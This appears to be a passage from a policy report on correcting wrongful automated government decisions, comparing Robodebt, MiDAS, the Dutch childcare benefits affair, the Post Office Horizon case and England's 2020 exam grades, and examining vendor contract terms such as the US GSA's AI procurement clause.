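| Correction | 10 points for seasonal work | To remove the correction if it is wrong or out of date |
| Final decision | Grant approved | To know what the applicant received |
| Reason for departing from the model | Seasonal-work rule | To distinguish a general rule from an official's judgement |

If the database keeps only the corrected score of 45, nobody can later tell whether the model has improved. Suppose the vendor fixes the fault and Reyes's raw score rises to the correct 38. The ministry's software would still add 10 points and approve the grant, turning a correct refusal into a mistake. Vendors may change a model often. Infinite Campus' guide *Graduation (Nevada)* (2024) describes the analysis behind the GRAD score as "ever evolving". A ministry should therefore reassess a sample of cases after each update, and keep the exact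 score even if its staff see only a risk level.

The reason an official records matters most when they disagree with the model. A specific reason, such as "counted the off-season as unemployment", identifies a fault that others can look for, while "score too low" adds nothing to the record. These records can later help the ministry find everyone the fault affected.

The ministry should arrange all this before the system goes into use. When the vendor's software also holds the underlying data, as Infinite Campus's does, the ministry needs a copy of the inputs as they stood on the day of the decision, because officials cannot use a pupil's attendance record from June to explain a score from October.

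## Undoing wrong decisions in bulk

When one fault has affected thousands of people, an agency cannot rely on each of them to appeal, because many will not know that anything went wrong. It needs a bulk reversal, which withdraws or remakes many decisions that share a fault. The agency first has to stop making new errors and find the people affected. It must then either remake each decision or cancel the whole group, and pay back what it owes. Even then, it may have to deal with harm that followed from the decisions, such as evictions and bankruptcies.

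### What a search costs

Suppose a benefits system makes 10,000 decisions a week and a single fault makes 4% of them wrong. If officials discover the fault after 30 weeks, the system has already made 300,000 decisions, 12,000 of them wrong. Each further week adds 400 wrong decisions, so the agency should stop using the faulty step, or at least hold back its results, before it starts looking for past errors.

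Staff then have to find the 12,000 wrong decisions. Reviewing a case takes 1.5 hours, so a full-time employee working 1,500 hours a year can review 1,000 cases. The total staff time depends on whether the records show which cases the fault could have affected. For example, if the fault affects only people who changed jobs, and the system records job changes, staff might need to review only 30,000 cases.

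| | Records narrow the search | Records do not narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases to review | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| Hours of work | 45,000 | 450,000 |
| Staff-years | 30 | 300 |
| Time for a team of 60 | 6 months | 5 years |
| Hours for each wrong decision found | 3.75 | 37.5 |

The agency could also skip the review and cancel all 30,000 decisions. If they are demands to repay £500 each, it would give up 18,000 valid demands worth £9 million, while reviewing the cases at £40 an hour would cost £1.8 million. But if the average demand were under £100, or if nearly all the demands were wrong, cancelling would be cheaper. Cancelling would also spare people months of waiting, which this calculation leaves out.

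Australia has cancelled a much larger class of debts partly for this reason. The government wiped 1.2 million small welfare debts, saying that pursuing such debts often costs more than it recovers, according to The Nightly's *Government wipes 1.2 million Centrelink debts as waiver threshold raised*.

Cancelling works best for debts and penalties, because an applicant whose refusal is cancelled still has no benefit. If the agency instead approves everyone in the group, it will pay some people who don't qualify, and in a country such as Germany it may be unable to take the money back.

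### Five reversals compared

The software played a different part in each of these cases. Only in some did it produce the wrong decision itself.

| Case | What the software did | Scale | Time before it stopped | Repayment or correction | What this could not restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | A rule-based system calculated debts from averaged income | About 433,000 people | Over 4 years | Most refunds within a year of the stop, compensation expected to run to 2028 | Lives, and years spent in hardship |
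| MiDAS, Michigan | A rule-based system made findings of fraud | About 40,000 people | Nearly 2 years | Refunds under a 2017 settlement, damages in 2024 | Homes, jobs and credit records |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | A learned model chose applications for officials to check | 43,753 parents recognised by the end of 2025 | Over a decade | Flat payments from 2021, many further claims still open | Homes, careers and family life |
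| Post Office, UK | Rule-based accounting software supplied false evidence | At least 736 people prosecuted | About 15 years | Mass quashing of convictions in 2024 | Time in prison, businesses and lives |
| Exam grades, England | A statistical model set grades | About 280,000 A-level grades lowered | 4 days | Higher grades within days | Some university places for that year |

### How Australia found and cancelled the Robodebt debts

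Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Federal Court judge Beach (2026) gives these figures in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. A tribunal had rejected income averaging in many individual appeals, but the government kept using it for everyone else.

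On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaged income alone. This stopped the new errors, but the agency, Services Australia, went on collecting many of the old debts for months. In *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program*, Manthorpe (2021), then Commonwealth Ombudsman, reported the agency's explanation that its software could not freeze these debts as a group. If someone owed several debts, the software divided each repayment among them in a set order, so a general freeze would also have stopped the collection of unrelated debts. Manthorpe thought the agency should have paused them all anyway. A pause only delays the collection of valid debts, but without one, someone on benefits may go without food to repay a debt they never owed.

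Nothing in the database showed which debts came from averaging, so staff had to check each record by hand. To find the most likely cases first, they looked for identical earnings in consecutive fortnights, a pattern that averaging produces. Few casual workers earn exactly A$1,000 every fortnight. Staff gave priority to debts where at least 90% of the earnings in the debt period were identical and consecutive. In February 2020 the agency widened the search to include debts from before its online system started and others it had missed because of limits in its software. It found more than 97,000 further averaged debts this way.

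Staff identified 525,648 averaged debts, about 70% of the roughly 750,000 the programme had raised. At 1.5 hours each, checking 750,000 debts would take 750 staff-years, but Services Australia said it had assessed 96% of them by the end of February 2020, just over three months after it began. Staff could probably work faster because they only had to decide whether a debt relied on averaging, not how much the person owed. They were not required to record the evidence for their answers, which made the sorting harder to check. The agency estimated that it might have missed 2,000 to 6,000 debts. By October 2020 it had found 113 more that qualified for a refund.

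On 29 May 2020 the government cancelled the whole class of averaged debts. The head of the department used an existing review power to set them aside and decide instead that each person owed nothing. Remaking each decision correctly would have required evidence of people's fortnightly pay, which the agency often did not have. Even after a refund, the agency could still raise a new debt for the same period from better evidence. Manthorpe asked the agency to tell people whether it intended to do so.

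Services Australia paid most refunds between July and November 2020, according to its *Robodebt refunds*. It still owes money to a very small number of former claimants because it lacks their contact or bank details. In September 2020, the agency knew of 5,833 people who had kept paying after it identified their debts as unlawful, through direct debits or similar arrangements that only they could stop.

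If someone had appealed and the tribunal had upheld a debt based on averaging, the agency could not refund it along with the others. In April 2021 it was still looking for a way to refund these debts. People who had used the proper procedure to challenge an unlawful debt and lost were therefore worse placed than people who had not appealed.

### Reviewing each parent's case in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay large sums in childcare benefits, often a whole year's benefit because of a small mistake. It used a machine-learning model to pick out risky applications, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. But officials carried out the checks, stopped the payments and applied the harsh repayment rules. They also investigated parents whom the model had not selected, so correcting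 the model would not have revealed everyone who had been wronged.

The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. It offered a flat €30,000 to parents who passed a first check. A caseworker then carries out a full assessment, examining each year of the file and listening to the parent's account. Parents receive 25% of the amount they were deprived of as compensation for material damage, plus €500 for every half-year their problems lasted, with a minimum total of €30,000.

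By April 2021 the Dutch government had finished 1,607 assessments. By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied, nearly all had received an outcome, and the government had recognised 43,753 as wronged, according to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). The average award was about €40,400.

About 14,740 of the recognised parents failed the first check and succeeded only at the full assessment. A quick check alone would have excluded a third of the people the government now accepts it wronged. About 60% of recognised parents received only the €30,000 minimum, according to the government's answers to the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). Many of them got an explanation and an apology from the long assessment, but no extra money. By the end of 2025, the government had also received 19,903 formal objections under its schemes and had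 resolved 11,200.

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation they were not entitled to. Part of the dispute concerns parents whose benefit stopped because they had supposedly not answered the tax authority's letters. The government had recognised some of these parents as wronged when it could not show that it had sent the letters. The responsible junior minister, Sandra Palmen, rejected the report in a letter to parliament (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026). She argued that records of outgoing post show only that the authority sent a standard letter, not whether or how the parent replied.

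Palmen has a fair point about what those records can prove. But the ministry cannot supply a correct number either, because it did not record failure to reply as a separate ground for recognition. To find out, it would have to redo every assessment, including the parent's account. Palmen refuses to do this because it would take too long and because the government promised recognised parents that they would not have to repay the money. A government that makes such a promise has to accept some overpayment, and it should estimate how much beforehand.

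### Quashing convictions by Act of Parliament

Britain's Post Office prosecuted branch operators for stealing money that its accounting software, Horizon, wrongly showed as missing. *Technology and Public Law* counts 736 wrongful prosecutions between 2000 and 2014. Horizon, built by Fujitsu, is rule-based and had ordinary programming bugs. Prosecutors presented its figures as reliable, and courts accepted them. Because the convictions were court decisions, ministers had no administrative decision to withdraw, and only an appeal court or Parliament could overturn them.

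Appeals were slow. By early 2024 the courts had overturned only about 100 convictions, and many people had never appealed. Some had lost their papers, and others wanted nothing more to do with the courts. In May 2024 Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which immediately quashed hundreds of convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. A conviction qualified if it met conditions such as these:

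- The person worked in a post office business that used Horizon.
- The offence was one such as theft, fraud or false accounting.
- It allegedly took place between September 1996 and the end of 2018.
- The Post Office or one of certain other prosecutors had brought the case.

Nobody had to prove that Horizon had caused the shortfall in a particular branch. This made the class much easier to define than Robodebt's, because court files normally show the date, the offence and the prosecutor. The government accepted that the Act would probably also clear some guilty people, so it required anyone claiming compensation under the new scheme to sign a statement that they had not committed the offence.

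Some lawyers objected that Parliament was overturning decisions that belong to the courts, and the government replied that the circumstances were exceptional. The Act left out convictions that the Court of Appeal had already considered and upheld, so some people were worse off because they had appealed, as with Robodebt.

The Act quashed the convictions before officials had traced everyone it cleared. Officials still had to find these people before paying them, and some might not know they had been cleared. The Act also did not change Horizon itself, which branches were still using.

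### How England withdrew exam grades in four days

In 2020 England cancelled school exams because of the pandemic. Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have achieved and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, worried that many teachers would be too generous, so it used a statistical model to adjust the results. The model calculated how many of each grade a school should get in a subject, mainly from the school's past results and its students' earlier attainment, then assigned those grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. People wrote the model's rules, but some of its parameters were learned from past data.

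A-level results, which universities use to admit students, came out on 13 August. About 39% of the grades were lower than those the teachers had given. Some of these reductions corrected generous grades, but a strong student at a school with weak past results could lose a grade because of how earlier students had done. On 17 August Ofqual and the government announced that every student would receive the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade.

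Officials could act this quickly because the exam boards already had a replacement grade for each student in their databases, so nobody had to search for the affected students or collect new evidence. Ofqual had designed the model itself and did not need to buy a change from a vendor. No grade went down, so no student lost a result they were relying on. Hundreds of thousands of students had received their results on the same morning, and their schools could compare those results with the teachers' grades. Robodebt's letters, by contrast, had reached people separately over four years, and many of them could not easily tell that the calculation was unlawful.

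The new grades did not undo everything that had happened in those four days. Universities had already turned students away and offered places to others. The admissions service UCAS estimated that about 15,000 students rejected by their first choice now met the conditions of their original offer. The government lifted its limits on student numbers, but some courses were full, so some students had to wait a year or go elsewhere. Many students taking vocational qualifications received their results late because the exam board Pearson decided to regrade their qualifications too.

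The teachers' grades also contained uncorrected errors. The share of A-level grades at A or A* rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%, and students whose teachers had graded strictly gained less than those whose teachers had graded generously. England replaced the disputed grades quickly because it did not try to work out what each student deserved.

### Harm that remains after a refund

Michigan's MiDAS system treated discrepancies in unemployment claims as evidence of fraud. The disputed findings date from October 2013 to August 2015, but MiDAS also searched six years of earlier claims. The state imposed penalties of 400%, so someone accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 faced a further $4,000 in penalties, plus interest. It seized tax refunds and took money from wages. *Technology and Public Law* reports that about 1,100 people filed for bankruptcy, which damaged their credit records for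 seven years and made it hard to rent a home or get a job. Returning the seized money did not remove the bankruptcies.

The 93% error rate often attributed to MiDAS applies only to findings that no human had reviewed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. By the time of the 2017 settlement on refunds, the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings were false and was still reviewing others. A lawyer for the claimants expected more than 35,000 people to be entitled to reversals.

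Far fewer people received damages. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that a separate lawsuit, begun in 2015, ended in January 2024 with $20 million for about 3,000 people. That was less than a tenth of the more than 40,000 people the agency had first estimated were affected. A 2019 state supreme court ruling had reduced the number who could claim, because people had to give notice within six months of losing the money. *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (MIRS, 2024) reports that the judge who approved the settlement praised the lawyers for recovering 100% or more for everyone they could represent.

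In Australia, Robodebt's victims received their refunds in 2020 and A$112 million in a settlement the following year. The royal commission later uncovered documents suggesting officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared that it was. The government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, which the court approved in June 2026. About 125,000 people had registered, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, well above the total it unlawfully claimed.

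Here too, there is a choice between treating people as a class and examining each case. Anyone who repaid an averaged debt and got no sufficient correction at the time can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving further loss. People who paid nothing, or whose recalculated debt was at least as large as the amount collected, can get A$1,000 if they show that the false debt harmed them. Alternatively, eligible claimants can submit evidence for an individual assessment, which may bring up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness and more for other losses. Beach expected the fixed payments to finish by February 2027 and the individual ones by July 2028. Running the scheme will cost an estimated A$56.9 million, or about A$455 per registered person.

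The settlement also covers some people who never had a debt themselves. If a false debt contributed to someone's death, a close relative or partner who became mentally ill as a result can claim. The judge wrote that no sum of money could be adequate for the suffering the scheme had caused.

A lump sum of compensation might raise someone's tax bill or reduce their benefits if it counts as income. The Australian parliament therefore passed a bill in September 2026 to exempt the Robodebt payments, as OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records. The Dutch government made a similar arrangement for compensated parents in the Netherlands but cannot do so for those who live abroad. It also cannot force their foreign creditors to pause debt collection, although Belgium has agreed to cooperate.

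Many Dutch parents are still waiting for compensation for further harm, such as losing income or a home. By June 2026 more than 20,000 had applied, and the Ministerie van Financiën expected the total to reach about 26,000. The original route, in which a committee assessed each person's actual losses, would have taken at least another ten to twenty years. The government now sends most people through two routes that pay standard amounts for particular kinds of harm. Those amounts may be too low for someone who lost a business, but a parent who wants a personal calculation must show that the benefits affair caused the loss.

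Even the standard amounts are taking longer than planned. The more popular route, run by a foundation called SGH, was completing about 300 claims a month in September 2026 and needed to complete at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). According to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026), by October the government was expected to miss its target of compensating everyone by the end of 2027, and Palmen said a year's delay would cost about €200 million. The budget for the whole operation is approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. Basic compensation totalled just over €1.7 billion by the end of 2025. The operation also covers paying off debts, supporting families and compensating children and former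 partners.

### When automated decisions are easier to reverse

There is a good argument that automated mistakes can be easier to undo than human ones, even though these cases make automation look dangerous. If 200 officials misjudge claims in 200 different ways, nobody can find the errors without reading every file. But the program that uses the wrong earnings figure for Joan Pryce makes the same mistake for everyone, so once officials understand her case, they know what to look for in all the others.

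*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that American agencies keep a dossier on each AI system, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. One audit of a system can then serve for many decisions, so the work of oversight can grow more slowly than the number of decisions. The same should be true of corrections, because an agency that knows what a version gets wrong and which decisions that version made does not need to investigate the cause again for each person.

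Correcting decisions in bulk could save a great deal of staff time. Suppose the agency with 300,000 decisions has kept every input and can run a corrected program on them overnight, and 12,000 results change. If staff check a tenth of these by hand, at 1.5 hours each, the work takes 1,800 hours. That is just over one staff-year, instead of 30 or 300.

For this to work, the agency needs several things that were often missing in the real cases:

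- The fault must be consistent enough to recognise. This is easiest with a rule-based system. With a learned model, the agency may have to compare two versions' results person by person.
- The agency must have recorded how it reached each decision. Robodebt left a recognisable pattern, but without a marker in the database staff still had to check the debts by hand.
- The records must also contain enough correct information to reach the right answer. A rerun can correct Pryce's award if the department has her net earnings, but it could not tell Services Australia what a casual worker had earned each fortnight.
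- The agency must have the legal power to change decisions without waiting for applications, including decisions that a tribunal has upheld.
- It must be able to stop collecting debts or enforcing penalties while it searches.

Human decisions can also meet some of these conditions. Teachers in England set the replacement grades, and the exam boards could substitute them quickly because the grades were already on record in a usable form. But in the Netherlands, software and officials had both contributed to the harm, and the records of letters sent did not show how parents had responded.

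Because automation is fast, a fault also produces more wrong decisions before someone finds it. Before Robodebt, Australian staff investigated about 20,000 of the highest-risk income discrepancies a year and used averaging only as a last resort. The automated programme raised about 750,000 debts in just over four years. Its errors were more alike than individual officials' errors, but there were far more of them to undo.

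## Contract terms that give governments control over a vendor's model

To reverse decisions in bulk, an agency needs records, a way to stop the faulty step and usually a corrected model. When a vendor runs the model, the agency has these only if the contract provides them or the vendor agrees to help. The agency has the most bargaining power before it signs, while several vendors are competing for the work.

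Suppose a ministry buys a model to score applicants for training grants. In the second year, officials discover that the model has been counting seasonal workers' off-season as unemployment since an update eight months earlier.

### What each term would let the ministry do

| Contract term | What it lets the ministry do about the fault | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of model changes | Trace the fault to the update | The vendor may not know that the update affects seasonal workers |
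| Right to keep an earlier version | Go back to the old version and rerun disputed cases on it | The old version may have other faults |
| Access to records | List every seasonal worker scored since the update | The decisions stay as they are |
| Audit and testing | Submit test applications that differ only in the off-season | The vendor need not repair what the tests find |
| Ownership of fine-tuned versions | Stop the vendor from reusing or withdrawing a version trained for the ministry | That version may not run without the vendor's original model |
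| Code or weights held by a third party | Take over the model if the vendor closes | The ministry still needs people and computers to run it |
| Fixed prices for corrections | Order a repair without negotiating an estimate | The repair may be slow unless there is also a deadline |
| Transfer of knowledge | Have its own staff check the vendor's diagnosis | Trained staff may leave |
| Help on exit | Move its data and settings to another system | Past mistakes remain |

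Some of these terms are much more useful together. Suppose the ministry has scored 9,000 people since the update, including 1,100 seasonal workers. If it can rerun those 1,100 applications on the old version and 260 results change, officials can start with those 260 files, which would take 390 hours at 1.5 hours a file. With the records but not the old version, they would have to read all 1,100 files, which would take 1,650 hours. Without records of who does seasonal work, they would have to read all 9,000 files, which would take 13,500 hours.

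The contract also has to keep the old version of the model available for as long as people can challenge decisions made with it. Officials may accept a British benefit claimant's request for reconsideration up to 13 months after the decision. An agency with that deadline would need each version for at least 13 months after the last decision made with it, and longer if cases go to court.

A fixed price helps only if both sides know what it covers. American states and their Medicaid contractors have argued over whether a fault was a defect or a change the state had to pay for. A contract could require the vendor to correct any result that conflicts with the law, whoever caused it, but the vendor would then charge more to cover the government's mistakes. It may be cheaper to agree on an hourly rate and a deadline, and to let the vendor make the repair before the two sides settle who pays.

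### Why source code in escrow is often of little use

In an escrow agreement, the vendor deposits a copy of its source code with an independent company, which releases it to the customer if an event listed in the agreement occurs. The listed events are typically the vendor's bankruptcy and its failure to support the product. A solvent vendor that denies anything is wrong would not trigger a release, so the ministry would have to list an unrepaired fault as a separate ground for release.

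The ministry would still need the vendor to run the released code if nobody on its own staff knew how the parts fit together. Similarly, in 2010 Michigan owned its Medicaid system but could not run it without Deloitte.

Code alone is even less useful with a learned model, because the parameters are stored separately. Without them, the ministry would have to retrain the model, which requires the training data and enough computing power. The vendor may have no right to hand over the data.

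If a deposit includes the weights, the ministry doesn't have to retrain the model, but a large model is still expensive to run. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory. If each specialised chip has 80 gigabytes, the ministry needs at least 13 chips just to hold the model, and more to serve many users at once.

Escrow makes more sense for a small model or a rule-based system. A competent analyst could run the regression equations in Australia's aged care tool on an ordinary computer. Even then, the ministry should test the deposit by having an outside engineer build the system from it and run last month's cases. If the results don't match the originals, the deposit is incomplete. The vendor also has to replace the deposit with every update, or the ministry may receive a version it stopped using years ago.

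### The American government's new clause

The US General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the federal government use. In March 2026 it published a draft clause for buying AI, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The draft gave the government an irrevocable licence to use a system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It also barred the system from refusing a request because of the vendor's policies.

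GSA added that this bar did not require "retraining of the model or alteration of model weights". Agencies could request modifications, but the draft did not oblige the vendor to make them. Even in its most demanding form, the clause gave agencies much more control over how they used a model than over what the model had learned.

GSA published a narrower version in June after contractors objected. The revised clause dropped both the "any lawful" licence and the ban on refusals, and limited the government to the purposes in its contract (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). It also stated that contractors need not disclose source code, weights or trade secrets (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). An agency that wanted the weights in escrow would therefore have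 to negotiate for them separately.

At the end of September, GSA issued the final clause as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its purchasing regulations without waiting for formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). GSA could still change the terms during formal rulemaking, which has yet to take place.

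| | March draft | June revision | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI capabilities in general | Large language models that process government data, except in common commercial products or where their use is incidental | Large language models the government is buying, including those in document and productivity tools |
| Notice of a harmful change | Within 7 days of identifying it | Within 7 days, or as soon as practicable if the change was unplanned | Within 7 days of identifying it |
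| Government's right to suspend use | Until the contractor resolves performance problems | Until the contractor resolves performance problems | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for shutdown costs if the agency ends the contract for cause | Reasonable costs, with no cap | A cap set by the contracting officer | At most 25% of the affected order |

The clause covers only large language models, which excludes most of the systems with the best-documented problems. It would not have applied to software like Robodebt, MiDAS or Houston's teacher scores, even if a federal agency had bought that software through GSA.

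### What the final clause does for reversal

The seven-day notice covers changes that materially increase bias, weaken safeguards or make results less accurate. The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, which may be long after it took effect. If an update harms seasonal workers in February and the contractor notices in October, a notice a week later meets the deadline, even though the ministry in the example would by then have eight months of wrong decisions.

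Before a contractor replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new versions side by side for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that "reasonable efforts" is not a guarantee. The overlap lets an agency compare the two versions on its own cases, but does not give it the right to keep the old one for later appeals.

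Many agencies buy from a contractor that resells another company's model and cannot promise to keep it available for longer than that company allows. If the company retires the model, the contractor only has to tell the agency within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available. For example, Anthropic gave notice on 30 September 2026 that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. A contractor that received the notice that day could have waited until 7 October to tell the agency, leaving it 54 days.

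The testing rights are stronger. The government can run its own automated tests on the system as its staff use it, and the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools. Instructions, connected documents and settings can all change a result, so a test of the vendor's standard model might miss the fault. Under the March draft, the government owned the tests and did not have to reveal them. Keeping them secret makes it harder for a vendor to improve its score without fixing the wider problem.

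The government can use these tests for other purposes too. The final clause allows it to look for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, was worried by the phrase and told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that its meaning could vary from person to person. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final wording left less room for political misuse than earlier drafts, but still some. The power to suspend a model at any time for wrongly refusing grants also lets officials suspend it for giving politically unwelcome answers.

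An agency has to be most careful about records. The March draft gave the government ownership of its inputs and of the system's outputs, including logs, and required tools for exporting them in open formats. The final clause excludes "technical system-level generated information" from outputs, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A contractor might argue that this exclusion covers the version number of the model that produced each result. An agency needs that number to find the decisions a faulty update affected, so it should ask for the number explicitly.

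The contractor must also provide a summary of the steps the system recorded, such as which documents it retrieved and which model handled the request. An official could learn from this summary that the system never opened an applicant's payslip. But the summary is, in the clause's words, "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", so officials cannot use it to prove why the model reached its result.

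When the contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete the government's data and anything developed specially for the government, including fine-tuned weights and backups, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. This protects confidential information but could destroy evidence needed for an appeal. Before the contract ends, the ministry would have to export its records and state in writing which model versions it wants kept.

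Similarly, an agency may be unable to run a fine-tuned version that it owns. The March draft gave the government ownership of versions customised for it, while the vendor kept the base model. Fine-tuning sometimes produces only a small file of adjustments that works with one particular base model, so the agency cannot use the file if it loses access to that model.

### What contractors objected to

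Contractors' most persuasive objection was that a small firm selling a chatbot built on another company's model has little power to make that company accept government terms. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence in the June version but called that version's obligations for developers of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) unworkable. BSA, which represents software companies, argued that firms providing a service based on a language model could rarely comply unless they built and ran custom systems for the government.

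GSA accepted part of this argument. The final clause passes obligations down only to subcontractors that handle government data, and prime contractors must use best efforts to vet them. As a result, the clause is easier to sign, but the company with the most power to correct a model may have promised the government very little.

The ban on refusals raised a technical problem. *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause*, by the law firm Ward & Berry, argues that vendors build safety mechanisms in during training, so it is difficult to remove them without changing how the model works. Research on model editing supports that concern. A filter that runs separately from the model is much easier to switch off.

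According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, GSA asked the public in June whether the clause dealt adequately with foreign control of a model, which could let someone covertly alter the government's results without any change of contractor. A company making a covert change will not announce it, so notice requirements cannot solve this problem, but regular tests on the same cases might.

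### Other governments' terms

According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, GSA wrote the clause to carry out M-25-22, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. The memorandum directed agencies to stop vendors from training models on non-public government data without consent and to guard against dependence on one vendor, for example through transfer of knowledge, portable data and models, and clear prices. These instructions apply to agencies, so they bind a vendor only if an agency puts them in the contract. GSA's March draft set detailed requirements for data portability but no price or deadline for corrections.

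The EU's model contract clauses are voluntary. A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published the current version in March 2025, with a full set for high-risk systems and a lighter set for others. The most useful term for someone disputing a decision requires the supplier to help explain an individual result, including the main factors behind it and what change in the inputs would have produced a different one. That explanation could show the ministry that Marsh's application failed because of the five-month off-season. But the clauses leave payment, liability and much of intellectual property to the rest of the contract, so a buyer who copies them and adds nothing may get a good explanation of a fault but still have to pay a lot to fix it.

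Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes template contract clauses for federal agencies to adapt. They cover both suppliers that build an AI system for the agency and suppliers that use AI while providing another service. The second group is easy to overlook. If a ministry hires a firm to assess grant applications and the firm's staff start using a chatbot, the ministry may be relying on a model it never chose and has no right to test.

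Of the three, GSA's clause gives a buyer the most specific rights to notice and testing, and agencies must use it where it applies. The EU's clauses do more to help a person find out why a decision went against them. A buyer could combine the two and add the terms it needs to reverse a decision, covering old versions of the model, repair deadlines and prices.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

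A customer may want control over a vendor's model for the opposite reason, because it fears the vendor will change the model against its wishes. This concern arose in the US Department of Defense's dispute with Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department refused any restrictions and reportedly insisted on using the model for "all lawful purposes", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

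The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, because a vendor that objects to a military operation might alter the model or withhold an update when soldiers depend on it. Anthropic answered in court filings that it could not change or disable a model already running on the military's systems, and that an update would need approval from the government and its cloud provider.

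These positions partly concern different times. A fixed copy on computers the customer controls will not change until someone installs a new version, which supports Anthropic's account. But the vendor decides what the next version learns and whether to supply it, so the customer still depends on the vendor, as the government argued. This is true of any vendor that supplies updates. The government can reply that a vendor with stated objections to some uses has a particular motive to interfere, and Anthropic can reply that stating limits openly is not evidence that it intends sabotage.

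The courts have reached different results. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, and the majority accepted the argument about the company's influence over its models. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

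A civilian agency can reduce the vendor's power over a deployed model by running a fixed copy itself and installing updates only after its own tests. The vendor then cannot change that copy, even to repair a fault, so the agency has to install the correction itself and may keep producing wrong results until it does.

### Whether agencies know enough to enforce these terms

An agency can enforce a right to be notified of changes to a model only if it can detect them. Kuehnert and colleagues examined vendors' disclosure forms and found that agencies often start with too little information. An agency that doesn't know how a model performed at the start will struggle to prove later that an update made it worse.

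Canada published its first public register of federal AI systems in November 2025, covering about 400 systems. A journalist or an applicant can learn from a register that a department uses a particular tool, which may be enough to prompt a question or a complaint. But the official managing the contract needs to know which version is running this week, what changed since the last one and which decisions each version produced, and a register that departments update only occasionally is unlikely to include that information.

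The ministry could collect much of this evidence itself. Before signing, it could choose 500 closed applications, including many from seasonal workers, and have experienced officials agree on the correct result for each. It would then run the applications through the model every week and after every announced change. If the model gets 480 right one week and 455 the next, the ministry has a reason to suspend it and at least 25 cases to show the vendor. The ministry would also learn of the change within a week, even if the vendor had not noticed it.

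This requires a few skilled people and the contractual right to run the tests. The Houston school district never checked its teachers' scores, so a right to audit would have made no difference unless the district had also paid someone to use it.

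## Switching a system off and replacing it

A ministry can often stop using a model that it cannot change. Changing a model takes the code or weights, or a vendor willing to do the work, but to stop using it, officials only have to decide cases another way. The Houston school district ended its contract with SAS without learning how the company calculated teachers' scores.

The law rarely requires officials to use a particular program. Section 6A of Australia's social security law, for example, lets the Secretary use computers but doesn't require it. Switching a system off achieves little, however, if the law prescribes how to reach the result. If the criteria in the aged care rules put Margaret Doyle at level 4, a delegate who applied them by hand would have to give her level 4 too.

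### Whether the agency can manage without it

Suppose the ministry that scores training-grant applicants receives 1,200 applications a week and must by law decide each one within six weeks. An official needs half an hour to decide one by hand, so the ministry needs 600 hours of casework a week. If each official spends 30 hours a week on cases, the work requires 20 officials, but the ministry has only eight.

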